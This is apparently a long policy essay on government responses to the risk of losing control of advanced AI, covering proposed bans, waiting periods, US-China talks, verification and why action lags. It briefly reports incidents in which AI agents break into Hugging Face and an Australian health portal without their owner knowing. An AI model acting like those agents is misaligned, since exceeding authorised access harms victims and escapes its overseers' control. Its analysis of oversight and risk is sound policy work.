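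Britain has a precedent for banning a technology in advance. In 2001 Parliament made it a crime to place a cloned human embryo in a woman's womb, although nobody was known to have done it. That law was easy to write because it banned one identifiable act. AI developers, by contrast, improve their models a little at a time, and no single day's work turns an ordinary model into a superintelligence. A limit on computing power would give the police something definite to check, but it would be a poor measure of danger, because Locksmith might need much less computing power than Scholar.

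Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits their bill would ban. This objection is strong against the "match or exceed" wording. A supporter could reply that the bill is meant to catch systems close to today's, since the sponsors think companies have already gone too far, but that would mean asking Congress to outlaw existing products, a much bigger demand than preventing a future machine.

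As an alternative to the bans, Amodei proposed that developers assess the risks before they train a model or use it internally, and that the government be able to block a model that fails independent tests. He also suggested that companies might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. This waiting period overlaps with the bans because, like ControlAI's draft, it is meant to keep people involved in automated AI research.

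Human approval and a 90-day wait could each reduce the other's weakness. Approval may become a formality when each researcher directs many agents. The wait gives people time to examine a model, but they might not use it. A law could combine the two without defining superintelligence. It could require outside evaluators to report during the wait and a named person to approve the next stage after reading their report.

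## What one country can do alone

A law that made developers wait 90 days and get human approval for each stage of automated research would bind only companies under that government's jurisdiction. Britain could bind few of the leading developers. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, and the others are mostly in the United States or China. The American government could bind most of them, but Trump and his officials believe that slowing them would give China the lead.

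### Countries without leading developers

Australia can do much by itself to prepare for another attack like the one in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent breached its Medicare data portal. It can repair the portal, keep patient records off internet-facing systems, decide who takes charge during the next attack, and practise running clinics without AI for a day. These measures would protect Australians whatever OpenAI, Washington or Beijing does. Britain is doing similar work. Burnham has ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber defences, according to the Prime Minister's Office. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reported that he told MPs the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

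Limits on development, however, depend on the countries that host the developers. If Australia banned the training of very large models, no leading developer would have to change its plans. A shared threshold, such as a level of hacking ability at which a company must stop and call in testers, works only if the host countries adopt it. Verification always needs another country's consent, because it means inspecting that country's data centres. Market access gives a country some leverage. Australia can require companies that sell there to report incidents quickly, as the EU does, but a company might give up a small market when it would not give up a large one.

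More than 100 scientists, officials and company staff from 13 countries discussed the balance between prevention and resilience in Singapore in May. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) made society's resilience a separate research area because recent incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They also wrote that coalitions usually address global AI risks better than single countries. Both points are sound, because resilience can limit the damage from an AI-assisted attack, or from a runaway system that people eventually contain, but would not save one country from a system that nobody could stop.

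Even national defence can depend on foreign companies. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September that when his team tried to use closed American models against OpenAI's agents, the models' safeguards blocked them. The team used an open Chinese model instead, according to Roytburg (2026), *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. American companies could fix this by approving defenders in advance, but a hospital in Brisbane would then depend on those companies' goodwill. A country with no developers of its own would be wise to keep a capable open-weight model on its own machines before it needs one. Relying on such a model gives the country a reason to oppose strict international limits on open models, even if it worries about loss of control.

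Smaller countries are also dealing with both superpowers. In July, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which had 37 members by November, mostly poorer countries. The United States leads Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on AI supply chains with 26 signatories. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* notes that Kazakhstan belongs to both, and that Australia agreed to an AI safety dialogue with Beijing days after signing a new Pax Silica declaration. These countries can't slow the race but can host the talks. Britain can also offer other governments the AI Security Institute's testers, as Burnham has now done.

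### The case for racing

People who want the United States to race argue that whoever first builds very capable AI will gain a huge, perhaps lasting, advantage in war and business. They think an American slowdown would not slow Chinese developers, so its only effect would be to let China take the lead. They trust the Chinese government with that power much less than their own.

In an interview after his May 2026 visit to Beijing, Trump said it was "a little hard" to propose guardrails "when we are competing", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In November he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China, argues that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that the best protection is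 for American laboratories to stay ahead. Not all such attacks come from Chinese models, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's, but a country with better models probably can find and repair its weaknesses sooner.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission took the argument furthest in November 2024, when it urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The commission's recommendations are not binding. The original Manhattan Project also gives reason for caution. American scientists began work on the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would get one first, but the project continued even after Allied investigators had learned, by the end of 1944, that Germany was nowhere near building one.

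In September 2026, Trump showed little willingness to restrain AI development. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reported that he had asked American AI companies not to slow down. He posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, the Associated Press reported. On the morning of his Washington summit with Xi Jinping, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Justice Department). Two days later he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led China by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

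A lead of 12 to 18 months is also a reason to think the United States could take some precautions without falling behind. A 90-day wait before a company used a new model to build the next would use up between a sixth and a quarter of that lead, though the wait would recur with every generation of models. The lead may be shorter, since the AI Security Institute estimates that the best open Chinese models trail closed ones in hacking skill by four to seven months, and 90 days is about half of that or more. But the institute compared only released models, and American companies have stronger ones they haven't released, so the actual gap may be larger.

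The argument also assumes that the race is mainly with China. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, thinks that the strongest pressure on American laboratories has come from one another. If so, a rule that bound all of them would relieve much of the pressure without China's agreement.

### Why racing may be worse for both sides

Jim Mitre of RAND warned that a moratorium might let China get ahead and turn the technology into a weapon, but that an American Manhattan Project might provoke China into racing when it otherwise would not. Hastings-Woodhouse studied how to make such a project safer and took no position on whether it should exist. She argued that its leaders should be ready to abandon the goal of building AGI quickly, because an uncontrolled system would be as dangerous in American hands as in Chinese ones, and people may not learn to control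 such systems in the few years the race allows.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two arguments fit together. Suppose a developer that rushes loses control of its system one time in five, and a careful developer one time in twenty. Suppose also that the United States reaches transformative AI first 80% of the time if both countries go at the same pace, but only 40% of the time if it is careful and China rushes.

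| What the countries do | People lose control | US first, in control | China first, in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rush | 20% | 64% | 16% |
| US careful, China rushes | 14% | 38% | 48% |
| Both careful | 5% | 76% | 19% |

The race argument is a good one against the United States slowing down alone. The chance of disaster would fall only from 20% to 14%, because the more reckless country would then usually finish first, and China's chance of winning would triple. On these figures, slowing alone makes sense only for an American who thinks a Chinese victory would be less than about a fifth as bad as losing control of AI. Someone who expects a loss of control to kill everyone might well think that. The race argument is weak against both countries slowing down, which would cut the chance of disaster to 5% and make each more likely to finish first with a working system than if both had rushed.

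Slowing down helps only if haste makes developers more likely to lose control. Promises to be careful are not enough, because China or the United States could break them. On these numbers, China could raise its chance of winning from 19% to 48% by agreeing to be careful and then rushing in secret.

### Checking that the other side complies

Amodei told the Security Council that governments should start with small agreements everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and then create a global alert system. Hastings-Woodhouse proposed a government project to develop verification, including controls built into AI chips. Both called for tools to be invented or built, but neither showed that the tools work.

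The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city and are hard to hide, and inspectors could count the chips inside. But the count would not show whether the chips were being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. METR could estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving only because the company opened its internal data to METR's staff. It is hard to imagine a Chinese laboratory giving Americans that access, or an American laboratory giving it to the Chinese. Inspectors could therefore probably verify a limit on the size of training runs much sooner than a limit on automated research, though the limit on automated research matters more.

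A writer for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, argued in July that binding agreements with real force were probably impossible for now. He proposed "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. This suits measures that slow development only a little, such as protecting models from theft and testing them before use, but not a long pause, for the reasons in the table. A May essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) offers some hope that China would do its part. It reported that Shanghai AI Lab had built its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic's Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's.

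### What the summits agreed

None of the international agreements on loss of control is a treaty, and no court or inspector can enforce them. In the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic" harm and named problems of control among the causes. They promised to study the risks together and develop their own policies, but did not commit to any particular measure.

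The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises a roundtable on loss of control chaired by Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister. Participants thought that existing models posed no existential risk, and repeated GO-Science's judgement from the week before that nobody could rule one out for future models. They suggested that tighter restrictions on some frontier development, or "potentially even a pause", might be suitable while safety research continued. They added that this would work only if governments could stop bad actors from getting round it. Britain published the summary as the summit's host and stated that it was not government policy.

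Ministers came closest to shared limits at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Representatives of 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on common thresholds for severe risks, and gave a model's ability to evade human oversight as an example. China attended but did not join that statement. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit in February 2025, but it produced none. The Paris declaration was mostly about inclusion and sustainability. Britain and the United States refused to sign it, and Britain complained that it didn't adequately address national security. The February 2026 summit in New Delhi focused on spreading AI's benefits. The summits' names also changed, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

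The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, now appears regularly, and a network of national testing institutes also survived. Both help governments understand the danger, but work on limits largely stopped.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials first met formally about AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the channel faltered after that meeting, according to The Next Web's *US and China reportedly plan a fresh round of AI talks*. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, though this is a political promise with no means of checking it. China had never said this before, as KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024) reported. The White House put the commitment in a statement and the official Chinese summary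 repeated it, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. Bessent said then that he wanted to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", according to Semafor, so the talks began with misuse by criminals and terrorists. Lawder reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Bessent also doubted there would be any discussions if China were leading. If he is right, the best time to bargain is while the United States still leads.

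Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York in September for what Beijing called the first dialogue on AI. After the Washington summit that week, a White House fact sheet announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's statement included both the dialogue and the channel. Neither obliges a government to report any particular event. An incident channel would not have helped in the first several days after the Hugging Face break-in in July, because OpenAI had not yet realised that its own agents were responsible.

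The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their governments described the result differently. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua did not report that Trump accepted this proposal. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two men had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without describing them, and said he was open to "reasonable" regulation as long as it did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value".

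The military agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent described it loosely, in a sentence that began with "any military decisions" and ended with only "major military actions". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has said which operations count as major or how compliance would be monitored. The Lima promise covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments wrote it down, so in that respect Shenzhen was a step back. Seven weeks earlier, the American defence secretary had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Even a written rule about military decisions would not apply to a company that lost control of its own system.

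Some critics think the talks could backfire. Supporters reply that the main benefit is seeing where the other side is heading, which does not require trust or a signed agreement. That seems to be what the two governments have gained so far.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham hopes to do better through the G20, whose leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027 (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026). The AI Security Institute is due to publish draft international standards before the G20 meets in Miami this December. The Compact is still a proposal. Even if every leader signs it, the Compact would bind a country only through that country's own legislation, because the G20 cannot pass laws or punish members.

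At the UN in September, Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" and cited the 2008 financial crisis, when small G20 working groups agreed principles that each country then implemented, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026), a Paraguayan newspaper report. The precedent is good in one respect, because most large economies did adopt tougher rules for banks. But in 2008 every government was losing money and wanted the crisis to end, whereas in 2026 the G20's most important member believes it is winning. When *The Economist* asked whether he could bring the United States and China to agree on supervising AI, the prime minister said it "feels challenging", according to Hornung's *Burnham*.

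Burnham's four guardrails also differ in how much they depend on other countries. Keeping advanced AI under human control everywhere requires cooperation from the United States and China, but a country can require openness about risks, incident reporting and independent checks on its own. The EU and California already require some of these by law. Britain could do the same for any company that sells models there, and later change its rules to match whatever the G20 decides. A country that already had a working law could also present it to the others in Manchester as an example.

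## Whether the gap between recognition and action is a failure

Neither Britain nor the United States has a law that would stop a company from handing its AI research over to machines, although officials in both countries have heard what could follow. Critics call this a failure. Their case comes down to an argument with four premises:

1. Governments know that people could lose control of very capable AI.
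2. The danger is likely enough, or grave enough, to demand action.
3. Some measures against it are worth their cost.
4. Governments have the power and the time to take those measures.

If all four are true, a government that does nothing is failing its citizens, whether or not the disaster happens. A family that lets its fire insurance lapse has made a mistake even if the house never burns down. But hardly any government has done nothing, so it is fairer to ask which measures each has neglected.

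### The employees' letter and Washington's response

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that later passed 1,300 signatures. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

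In an open letter, frontier lab employees wrote that AI development might soon accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They said that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody had the tools to slow everyone at once. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. One such tool might be a way to verify what a Chinese data centre was using its chips for. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, stressed that the letter asked only for the ability to slow down later. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

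About six weeks later, New York Times reporters Sanger and Volz found "almost no substantive response" (*As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*). Within days, Trump called the fear that superintelligence might threaten human existence a hoax and said he would not allow a slowdown, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* (2026).

The government then began to act. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The big AI companies had just signed a voluntary accord on outside audits and promised in it to stop their systems hacking others in "unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. On 3 December officials and six companies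 agreed that the companies would hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported.

The accord is a real response, but it addresses whether each company controls its own models. The employees wanted a way to slow every company in several countries at the same time, and an auditor at OpenAI does not help with that. The new talks with China come closer, but they have not yet produced a way to verify anything.

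### Do governments know?

The obvious objection is that a government does not hold a single view. Burnham says the danger is real, Trump denies it, and many officials who worry about AI have hackers and terrorists in mind.

In Washington, however, the president's closest staff are aware of this danger. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times, found that Wiles, Bessent and others had met almost daily for months to discuss the risks. One senior official called Anthropic's Mythos model a "red flashing light". The attack on Hugging Face added a fear of models that nobody could control. The aides have tried to persuade Trump that AI has serious drawbacks, with little success.

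A government that knows of a warning ought to look into it and be able to say why it disagrees, so knowing of the warning is enough to support the charge of failure. Britain and the United States know of it, and the other governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration probably do too. It would be unfair to assume that every government does.

### Does the danger demand action?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials feared that Pakistani scientists might help al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon. Vice President Dick Cheney held that the government had to act even if the chance was only 1%, because the consequences would be so terrible. Sanger and Volz contrasted this "1 percent doctrine" with the calm in Washington about AI, which Hubinger estimated had a more than 10% chance of causing human extinction within a decade.

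The doctrine is a poor guide, though. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Cheney wanted officials to respond to a 1% chance as if it were a certainty. That ignores the other 99%, and it gives no way of choosing between two unlikely disasters. Trump could answer that a slowdown has at least a 1% chance of letting China dominate the world for good, and he would then have to treat that as certain too. It makes more sense to match the response to the odds, so that a small chance of disaster justifies modest precautions but not drastic ones.

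Others think the fear is manufactured. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that train AI, blamed the cybersecurity industry for it. After Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer who had warned about "superhuman systems", publicly resigned, David Sacks told Fox News that the resignation was a coordinated media operation "designed to scare the public". He also said that political actors gain from fear in an election season, and that the companies should stop pretending their motives were "purely altruistic", according to The Tribune's *If they can't do it, step aside*. Vice President JD Vance found it odd that AI companies were begging for regulation and suspected a "Trojan horse".

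This argument has some merit. A large company can afford rules that would ruin a small competitor. The industry has also raised alarms before. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it that November, and no disaster followed.

But Huang and Sacks have financial incentives too. Huang sells chips that a slowdown would leave unsold, and Sacks's investment firm holds stakes in SpaceX and many AI start-ups. Huang's explanation also does not fit the July letter, whose signatories work for AI developers rather than security firms. Hugging Face, which had no reason to advertise a weakness in its own defences, found the intruders before OpenAI knew they were there.

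Sacks made a better point about evidence. In June he said there was "very little evidence" of an imminent catastrophe but that "we're open to evidence", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. The break-in happened a month later. By September he argued that the risks could be managed, and that a company unable to control its product should stop. He thought existing product-liability and fraud laws were mostly sufficient.

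Liability law helps when the victim can sue and the company can pay. It would probably serve Hugging Face well enough, but it can't compensate anyone for a permanent loss of control. Sacks is right that any company may slow down without permission, but each fears that its rivals would carry on.

The Institute for Progress checked the letter's claims and found good support for the claim that companies are getting close to automating their research. In one Anthropic project on an open problem in AI safety, the company's models achieved a 97% improvement, while two human researchers given a similar time (five to seven days) achieved 23%. The claim that automation would be dangerous was much harder to test, and the Institute called the risks plausible if progress speeds up a lot. Evidence of this quality justifies investigating and preparing, but whether it justifies a halt depends on the halt's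 downsides and whether it would work, and informed people still disagree about both.

### Which measures are worth their cost?

The Institute for Progress set five tests for a low-regret measure. It should target only work that could do serious, irreversible harm. It should barely slow the spread of existing AI. It should be cheap, or useful for another reason, if the danger proves small. It should not put the more careful companies and countries at a disadvantage, or set up a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

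A law protecting employees who warn officials about a dangerous model is easy to justify, because it delays no product and would help even if the employee turned out to be reporting ordinary negligence. A ban on new data centres is hard to justify, because it would hold back software that reads hospital scans along with the risky research.

Six of the Institute's 23 recommendations concern the tools that the employees asked for. They include a government-industry consortium to develop ways of verifying what AI hardware is doing, prizes for inventors, and a data centre designed from the start so that outsiders can check it. These six are the best on the list because verification takes years to develop and commits nobody to a slowdown.

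Seven others are meant to extend the American lead over China, for example by tightening controls on chips or building more power stations and data centres. Some of these seem to fail the Institute's own tests. Chip controls reduce American firms' sales and may make China less willing to accept inspectors, and more data centres would speed up the research that the Institute wants to be able to slow. The Institute replies that a longer lead gives the United States time and bargaining power, which is true only if the government uses the time.

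Congress also has draft laws to consider. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, lists several that would cover models companies use only internally. The FRONTIER Act, the same bill that would override state laws, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from internal use and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would cover internal models that can substantially speed up AI research.

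In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argue that governments should spend far more while regulating less. Their reasons are that nobody knows what transformative AI will be like, that governments will have to oversee it somehow, and that building the capacity to do so takes years. They want governments to gather information, hire experts and test models now, and to hold back from heavy rules until they know more. Because the stakes are so high, they think a measure is worth its cost even if there is a 95% chance that the money is wasted.

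Rough arithmetic supports them. When American regulators decide whether a safety rule is worthwhile, they value a life at about $13 million. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI will kill all 340 million Americans, which makes 3.4 million expected deaths. The $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress wants for the federal testing centre would pay for itself if it reduced that risk by one part in 500,000. But nobody could measure so small an improvement, and a useless programme would pass the same test on paper. The calculation shows that money is seldom a good reason to refuse, but it doesn't help a minister choose between programmes.

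The main objection to acting early is that early rules are often wrong, and Winter and Bullock largely accept this. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home audio taping that the personal computer soon made obsolete. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run of a leading model's base. That figure excludes earlier experiments, so the comparison overstates the difference, but a threshold fixed in the statute would still have become outdated quickly. Winter and Bullock recommend leaving such definitions to an agency that can update them.

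Governments may also misuse the tools they build. Winter and Bullock accept that a regulator with new tools may look for reasons to use them. They accuse the Pentagon of abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation. They therefore leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals.

That caution is reasonable, but it leaves out the power to stop a system that has escaped its owner, a power that is hard to improvise. Their plan is also vague about when the waiting should end, so a government could keep gathering information indefinitely. The Institute for Progress is clearer, and wants officials to define in advance which kinds of automated research would be too dangerous and to push companies to move staff and computers to safer work once a threshold is crossed.

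Resilience may even help a country compete. In a RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that what matters is the benefit left after a country has paid for its accidents. Suppose, with invented figures, that one country adopts advanced AI a year before a more careful one. AI earns each of them $100 billion a year, but accidents cost the early country $40 billion a year and the careful one $10 billion. Three years after the early country's adoption, both have gained $180 billion, and the careful country then pulls ahead. The argument fails if the first country to build such systems gets an unbeatable advantage, so it answers ordinary worries about competitiveness but not the full case for racing.

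The US government has already taken some low-regret measures against hackers, which did not require certainty about the threat. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump's June order set up a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies can find and repair software flaws, and was meant to bring AI-based defences to rural hospitals and community banks.

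### Do governments have the power and the time?

The American government has used more power over AI companies than Trump's remarks suggest. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because its capabilities resembled those that had worried them in Anthropic's models. Nolan noted that the administration did this with few rules and little transparency. It seems the president's staff can use old trade law to hold back a release, but export controls are much less suited to restraining a model that a company never sells.

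The objection about time is more serious. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of the car. In the early twentieth century a Royal Commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from unsealed roads, so a government that legislated confidently then would have targeted dust.

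Walport's 2016 paper, which raised concerns about admissions software, may be the AI equivalent. At the other end, AI is already becoming hard to remove. A 2026 Deloitte survey, cited by Jackson, found that almost a quarter of the companies using AI made at least moderate use of agents, and only one in five had a mature way of governing them.

Collingridge thought governments should still act, and he advised them to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse, which is close to what Winter and Bullock recommend. His dilemma also takes ignorance as given, but a government can pay to reduce it. Britain learned a good deal about frontier models within two years of founding its testing institute, and it could have started earlier. Both halves of the dilemma can excuse the same government only if there was no time in between when it knew enough and could still act. Britain had such a time in 2023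 and 2024, after GO-Science had described the danger and while the Labour Party was promising a law.

Ben Buchanan, a former adviser to Biden, told Sanger and Volz that with exponential progress a government can only respond too early or too late, and that the world has missed its chance to be too early. He helped to run American AI policy for part of the time when that chance was open. His view has some support in the Institute for Progress's report that the length of software task AI can complete doubles roughly every seven months. At that rate, if a law takes two years to write and bring into force, the length will grow about elevenfold in the meantime.

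Even if it is too late for an ideal response, governments can still prepare. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028, while a simple forecast by METR has AI doing over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Either date leaves time to protect whistleblowers, hire testers and rehearse a plan, but perhaps not to invent reliable verification, which is why the employees wanted work on it to start in July. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Washington security think tank CNAS, made a similar point eight months before the employees did. It argued that safeguards take time to develop, so a government that waits for complete evidence will have none ready, and that a disaster could then turn the public against AI, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did with nuclear power.

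### Explaining the gap and excusing it

An explanation for a government's inaction does not necessarily excuse it, just as reading a text message explains why a driver hit a cyclist but does not excuse him. To excuse its inaction, a government would have to show that it could not reasonably have done otherwise.

Reporters have found several causes of Washington's slow response, many of them involving phone calls. By May 2026 a White House team had spent months negotiating an order that would have required a longer government review of new models. Sacks persuaded Trump to scrap it in a last-minute call, which surprised Wiles and Bessent. They later got Trump to sign the weaker June version. In the late summer Demis Hassabis of Google proposed an industry-funded body to set safety standards, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Musk and Huang told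 Trump that they objected, partly because the body might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Trump did not approve it.

Much of this comes from people whom the Wall Street Journal did not name, but Michael Garcia, who left a senior policy post at CISA in June, told Sanger and Volz much the same on the record. He said that executives call the president when they hear of a new policy, which is then changed or dropped, and that officials learn not to propose anything because of "a fear of getting ahead of the president".

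Donations are a weaker explanation than they seem, because the AI executives who give generously to Trump's causes include people on both sides. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife have given $25 million, but OpenAI has asked for mandatory testing.

No committee in Congress is the natural one to take charge of AI, because it affects jobs, defence and most other subjects. Until September many members thought about AI mainly because voters disliked data centres. Nobody in the executive branch was responsible for the whole problem either, and in November 2025 CNAS had urged the government to make the testing centre its lead agency for AI risk. Clayton's task force now has part of that responsibility. Its duties include "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. Trump also said its job was to ensure that America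 continues to lead the world, so it has the same divided purpose as Burnham's Cabinet committee.

Research on neglected warnings describes similar causes. In *Predictable Surprises* (2004), the business scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins described disasters whose causes leaders knew about in advance. Typically the problem was getting worse, the remedy would cost money at once and bring benefits later, and a small group that gained from delay worked to prevent a response. Governments can also fail to act on warnings without anyone being selfish. Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor argued that American analysts had signs of the coming attack but could not pick them out from a mass of irrelevant ones. White House officials likewise complain of mixed messages from AI executives, some of whom want a slowdown while others say there is nothing to fear.

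Voters also contribute to the gap between recognition and action. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American federal disaster spending with election results. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, although each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. This suggests that a president would gain little electoral support by preventing an AI catastrophe.

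How far these causes excuse someone depends on their power to change them. Garcia's former colleagues have a good excuse because they could not overrule the president. Members of Congress have a partial excuse, since passing any federal law is hard (27 bills became law in 2023, by Winter and Bullock's count), but they could still have done more than hold hearings. Telephone calls do not excuse Trump, since he can decline them. He also put someone in charge of AI less than ten weeks after the letter, so not having anyone in that role was never a serious obstacle. Competition with China excuses him only from measures that would slow American companies alone, which protecting whistleblowers would not do.

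Trump might reply that he settled the question by judging that losing to China is the greater danger. Elected leaders are entitled to make such judgements, and this one may be right. But he announced it in September, and the White House did not mention a report from his science advisers on AI's risks until November. It is bad practice to decide before anyone has assessed the risk, even if the decision turns out well.

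A government is responsible for how it divides up its work, so it can fail even when most of its officials have decent excuses. The charge of failure therefore holds against the American government on cheap measures such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and research into verification. It also holds against the British government for not delivering the law it promised in 2024 and not publishing a plan. The lack of a pause has not been shown to be a failure, because reasonable people still dispute what a pause would cost and whether it would work.

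### A danger that Britain had scored and planned for

A proper risk score, a plan and a responsible department may not be enough to close the gap between recognition and action. Britain had all three for pandemics before 2020. Officials had long ranked pandemic flu among the gravest risks on the national register, with a worst case of hundreds of thousands of deaths. The health department was responsible for it, and the government had a strategy written in 2011. In 2016 officials rehearsed a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, an international comparison, ranked Britain second in the world for readiness. Covid-19 then killed more than 200,000 people in the country.

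The first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published in July 2024, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The 2011 strategy assumed a flu virus that would spread whatever the government did, so it dealt mostly with managing illness and deaths and hardly at all with stopping infection. When a coronavirus arrived, ministers soon abandoned the strategy. The risk register had a separate entry for new infectious diseases, but the 2017 edition put the death toll from an outbreak of one at no more than about 100.

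Officials had better information than that. Another 2016 exercise imagined an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus, and raised the need for contact tracing and quarantine, but little came of it. By June 2020 the government had finished acting on fewer than half of the 22 lessons from Cygnus. Some of the staff who should have done the work had moved to preparing for a no-deal Brexit. The Inquiry called the emergency planning system "labyrinthine" and criticised ministers for not challenging the narrow advice they received.

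An AI plan could go wrong in the same way. Governments find it easiest to imagine a criminal or a hostile state using AI to attack a bank, and the American review of new models tests for little except hacking. If the emergency turns out to be a company's own agent acting against its owner, officials may find that they have again planned in detail for the more familiar danger. Hallett recommended that officials use a range of scenarios for each risk instead of relying on a single worst case, which would be good advice for AI too once it has an entry.

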